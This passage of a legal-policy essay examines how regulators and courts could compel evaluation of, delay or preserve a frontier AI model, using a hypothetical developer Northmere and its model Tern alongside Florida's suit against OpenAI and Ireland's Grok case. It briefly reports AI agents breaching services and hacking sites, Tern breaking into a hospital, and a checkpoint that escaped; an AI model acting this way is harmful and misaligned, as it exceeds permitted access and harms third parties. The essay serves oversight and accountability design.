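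A government plaintiff does not automatically get an easier test for a preliminary injunction. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the federal labour agency wanted the company to reinstate workers it had dismissed during a union campaign. The Supreme Court applied the ordinary test because Congress had not clearly replaced it. But Section 13(b) of the FTC Act specifically directs judges to weigh the equities and the FTC's likelihood of success, and does not mention irreparable harm, so the FTC probably still has an easier test to meet.

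Under either legal test, an authority that wants access to a model has to show that the model will probably cause harm, and it may need the evaluation it has been refused to show this. It would be sensible for the authority to sue first, then ask the judge for early discovery of existing evaluation results and use them to support an injunction. In Northmere's case, the transcripts of the break-in might be enough to justify a short delay while a neutral expert examined Tern.

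In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before holding a full hearing. An order issued without notice to the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without the other side's consent. The combined 28 days would cover the 20 business days that Northmere's testers wanted. But the judge would have to believe that harm was imminent, and would normally expect to hear from Northmere within days.

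### Florida's request to stop OpenAI's model development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten counts, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, failure to warn users and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. Most concern how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT and how the chatbot treats children and other users.

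OpenAI first moved the case to a federal court, arguing that Florida's claims depended partly on a federal law about children's privacy. On 10 July the state asked the federal judge to send it back, arguing that it was suing only under Florida law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on 14 September that the state had won that argument. The dispute over which court would hear the case took about three and a half months.

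On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. The order would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting the product's safety, or designing it to prolong conversations.

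Florida's lawyers relied heavily on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian health statistics portal. They also quoted OpenAI's leaders calling for regulation, and told the court that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

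Florida's deceptive and unfair trade practices law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against a company that has broken the law or is likely to. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the government seeks an injunction to protect the public. If the judge did so here, Florida would not have to prove irreparable harm, which is the hardest part of the federal test.

OpenAI replied in a press statement. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reports that the company had announced three days before the filing that it was pausing training of its most capable models, and that it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also said it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a fair answer to the quotations in the filing, because a chief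 executive can favour a rule that slows every developer without agreeing that his company should stop alone.

No ruling appears to have been public by late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning one. The requests about advertising and minors follow from Florida's claims, but the request about model development fits them poorly because training a model does not deceive a consumer. Public nuisance and negligence might cover agents that attack other people's computers, but none of the incidents on the published list clearly harmed anyone in Florida, so the state would have to argue that a future incident could.

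A judge would also struggle to write the order. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, but the published accounts of the request do not specify who would approve a model, what they would test or how safe the model would have to be. No Florida statute supplies those standards either, so the judge would in effect have to design a licensing scheme for a company in California. Eight more state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). If several of them asked for similar orders, one judge might approve an evaluator that another had rejected.

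OpenAI can argue that its pause in training leaves nothing urgent for the court to prevent, but Florida can answer that OpenAI alone decides when the pause ends. A narrower order might suit the evidence better. The judge could require OpenAI to give notice before it resumes training and to let a neutral expert confirm that the test environments are isolated from the internet. This would address the incidents directly and leave questions about licensing to legislators.

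If an injunction wrongly stopped a developer's work for three months, the developer might never recover the cost. Private plaintiffs normally have to post a bond to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong, but a Florida judge can excuse the state from posting one.

### The Irish case over Grok

An Irish case from 2024 shows how quickly a narrow request can work. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, believed X was unlawfully using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X let users opt out only after it had started using their posts. In early August the regulator asked the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit this use. It relied for the first time on section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which allows such an application when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights.

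On 8 August, within days of the application, X undertook in court to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X agreed to make the undertaking permanent, and the court struck out the proceedings without deciding whether X had broken the law. The regulator had meanwhile asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, for an opinion on personal data in AI models. The Board published it that December.

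The regulator asked X to give up one set of data, which harmed the company much less than stopping work on Grok would have. That probably explains X's quick agreement better than any weakness in its legal case. The undertaking did not stop X from launching Grok-2 on 13 August, and the regulator's public statements did not mention withdrawing any model already trained on the posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened a full inquiry into the training of Grok.

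The case concerned data, and the regulator did not ask to test a model. An authority seeking access to Tern could still use the same method. It could ask Northmere to promise not to launch until evaluators had finished one short test, and go to court only if Northmere refused.

### Who bears the delay

Who needs an urgent order depends on whether the recipient of a demand must comply while a challenge to it is pending. A challenge has suspensive effect if the recipient need not comply until the challenge is decided. A challenge to an EU access decision does not have suspensive effect, but the recipient of a US investigative subpoena can usually wait for the authority to go to court before complying.

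The UK combines the two approaches. Under section 146 of its Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner can issue an assessment notice, which requires an organisation to let officials check how it handles personal data. The notice can require the organisation to give access to premises, documents and equipment and to make staff available for interview. A 2025 Act also provides for notices that require a report by an approved outsider, which resembles a compulsory audit.

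The organisation ordinarily has 28 days to appeal to a tribunal. The notice cannot require anything before that period ends, and if the organisation appeals, it need not comply until the appeal is over. The Commissioner can remove this protection by explaining in the notice why compliance is urgent. The organisation then has at least seven days to comply. The Commissioner can allow even less if the notice also identifies a suspected breach or offence, explains why seven days is too long, and does not cover someone's home. The organisation can ask a court to set aside the claim of urgency.

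This arrangement seems better than the other two, because the regulator has to justify acting quickly in each case and the company has somewhere to dispute that. The regulator would have to explain why it could not wait to inspect records that Northmere had a duty to keep. If it wanted to see a system before launch, it could cite the launch date as the reason for urgency. However, the power would help little with Tern's hacking ability, because it covers only the handling of personal data.

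| Demand | While a challenge is pending | Who bears the delay | What can reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU access decision | The duty continues | Developer | A judge suspends the decision |
| US investigative subpoena | The recipient can usually wait | Authority | A judge orders compliance |
| US discovery order | The duty continues | Developer | A judge suspends the order |
| UK assessment notice | An appeal suspends the duty | Regulator | The Commissioner justifies urgency |
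| Preliminary injunction | The developer must obey | Developer | A judge suspends or lifts the injunction |

### Northmere's calendar

The table assumes that every authority acts on 1 March 2027, eight weeks before Tern's planned launch on 26 April. It also assumes that EU law covers Tern, that each demand is valid, and that Northmere resists for as long as it safely can. The dates are based on how long real disputes took, and they are only a rough guide because most of those disputes did not involve AI models.

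| Route | What happens | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court application on a narrow point | Northmere gives an undertaking | Early March 2027 | Irish case against X |
| Urgent UK assessment notice | Northmere must comply | 8 March 2027 | Seven-day minimum |
| EU access decision, not suspended | Evaluators get access | 15 March 2027 | Assumed two-week deadline |
| **Planned launch of Tern** | | **26 April 2027** | |
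| State attorney general's subpoena | Judge orders compliance | Mid-May 2027 | New York's subpoena to Donald Trump |
| Hospital's request for a discovery order | Hospital gets usable records | 8 June 2027 | 99 days in the OpenAI copyright case |
| EU access decision, provisionally suspended on 15 March | Provisional suspension ends | 20 June 2027 | 97 days in Facebook's case |
| EU interim measure | Commission adopts it | 21 June 2027 | 112 days in its case against Broadcom |
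| Ordinary UK assessment notice | Tribunal decides the appeal | August 2028 | About 17 months in Clearview AI's case |
| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC goes to court | May 2029 | Its demand to Match Group |
| Challenge to the EU access decision | General Court gives judgment | Spring 2030 | About three years in Meta's case |

In 2019 the European Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop enforcing exclusivity terms against some of its customers, 112 days after opening its investigation. It was the Commission's first interim measure in a competition case for 18 years. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, appealed against a UK fine and an order to delete data, both issued in May 2022. The tribunal ruled in October 2023, and the dispute continued on further appeal.

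Only the first three routes would produce a result before the launch. The Commission could act faster than the 112 days it took against Broadcom, since nothing in Article 5(3) requires it to take that long. But it would first have to collect evidence, write reasons that could survive a court challenge and probably hear from Northmere. Doing this in eight weeks would be very quick for an institution that seldom uses such powers.

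A result that arrives after the launch can still be useful if people are still using the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 a little over four months later. If Northmere moved at the same pace, it would replace Tern in early September 2027. The state's order, the hospital's records and a delayed EU evaluation would all arrive before then. The UK tribunal's decision would come almost a year after the replacement. By the time of the EU judgment, Northmere would be on about its eighth model since Tern.

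An authority can partly avoid this problem by describing its target broadly. A demand for access to "Tern and any later version developed from it" would still apply after Northmere released a small update. It would probably not cover a successor from a new training run, and a judge might reject a demand for every future model as too vague. If Northmere released such a successor, the authority would have to start again, though it could use what it had learned about Tern to write a more precise demand.

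### Keeping the old model available

A ruling is of little use if Northmere has already deleted the model. An authority should usually ask for a preservation order first, because it costs far less than an order to delay the launch. Preservation is also practical. If Tern had two trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, its weights would take up four terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

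An evaluator trying to reproduce the break-in at the hospital would need not only Tern's weights but also the instructions Northmere gave it, its filters, the tools it could use, the settings that control how it chooses its answers, and the software connecting these parts. The order should therefore cover the complete system as it ran on the day of the break-in, and the logs of what it did. It should also name training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A company may routinely delete these, and one of them could be the version that escaped.

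Northmere should also give the court or regulator a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator who opened the files in 2030 could then confirm that nobody had changed them. Northmere would also have to keep the software and suitable hardware available, because files that no available machine can run would be poor evidence.

US courts can order all this in a lawsuit, and a state attorney general can demand it by letter, as Alabama's did after the Hugging Face attack. In the UK, an organisation that has received an assessment notice commits a crime if it destroys material the notice covers in order to keep the Commissioner from seeing it.

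The AI Act does not expressly let the Commission order a provider to preserve a model's weights. The Commission could include preservation among the conditions in an access decision, or order it as an interim measure under Article 5(3), which mentions a market ban only as an example. A court would accept a preservation order much more readily than a ban, but the Commission would still need to show urgency and a prima facie infringement. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission a clearer power to order preservation by large platforms. In January 2026 it used that power to order X to keep its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

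Preservation also creates privacy and security risks. When Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, the company had to retain conversations that users had asked it to delete. The parties later agreed to end the continuing duty, which stopped in late September. An order about Tern should cover internal test logs in full but only a defined sample of customers' conversations, with identifying details removed. A stored model that can attack hospitals would also be a target for theft. Northmere could encrypt it, keep it offline and give part of the key to a court-appointed expert, so that neither could open it alone.

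If the old version of Tern were kept intact, the hospital could still prove in 2030 what the model was able to do in 2027. The Commission could compare the old version with the current one to find out whether Northmere had fixed the fault or carried it over. Keeping the old version would not undo harm that Tern had already caused.
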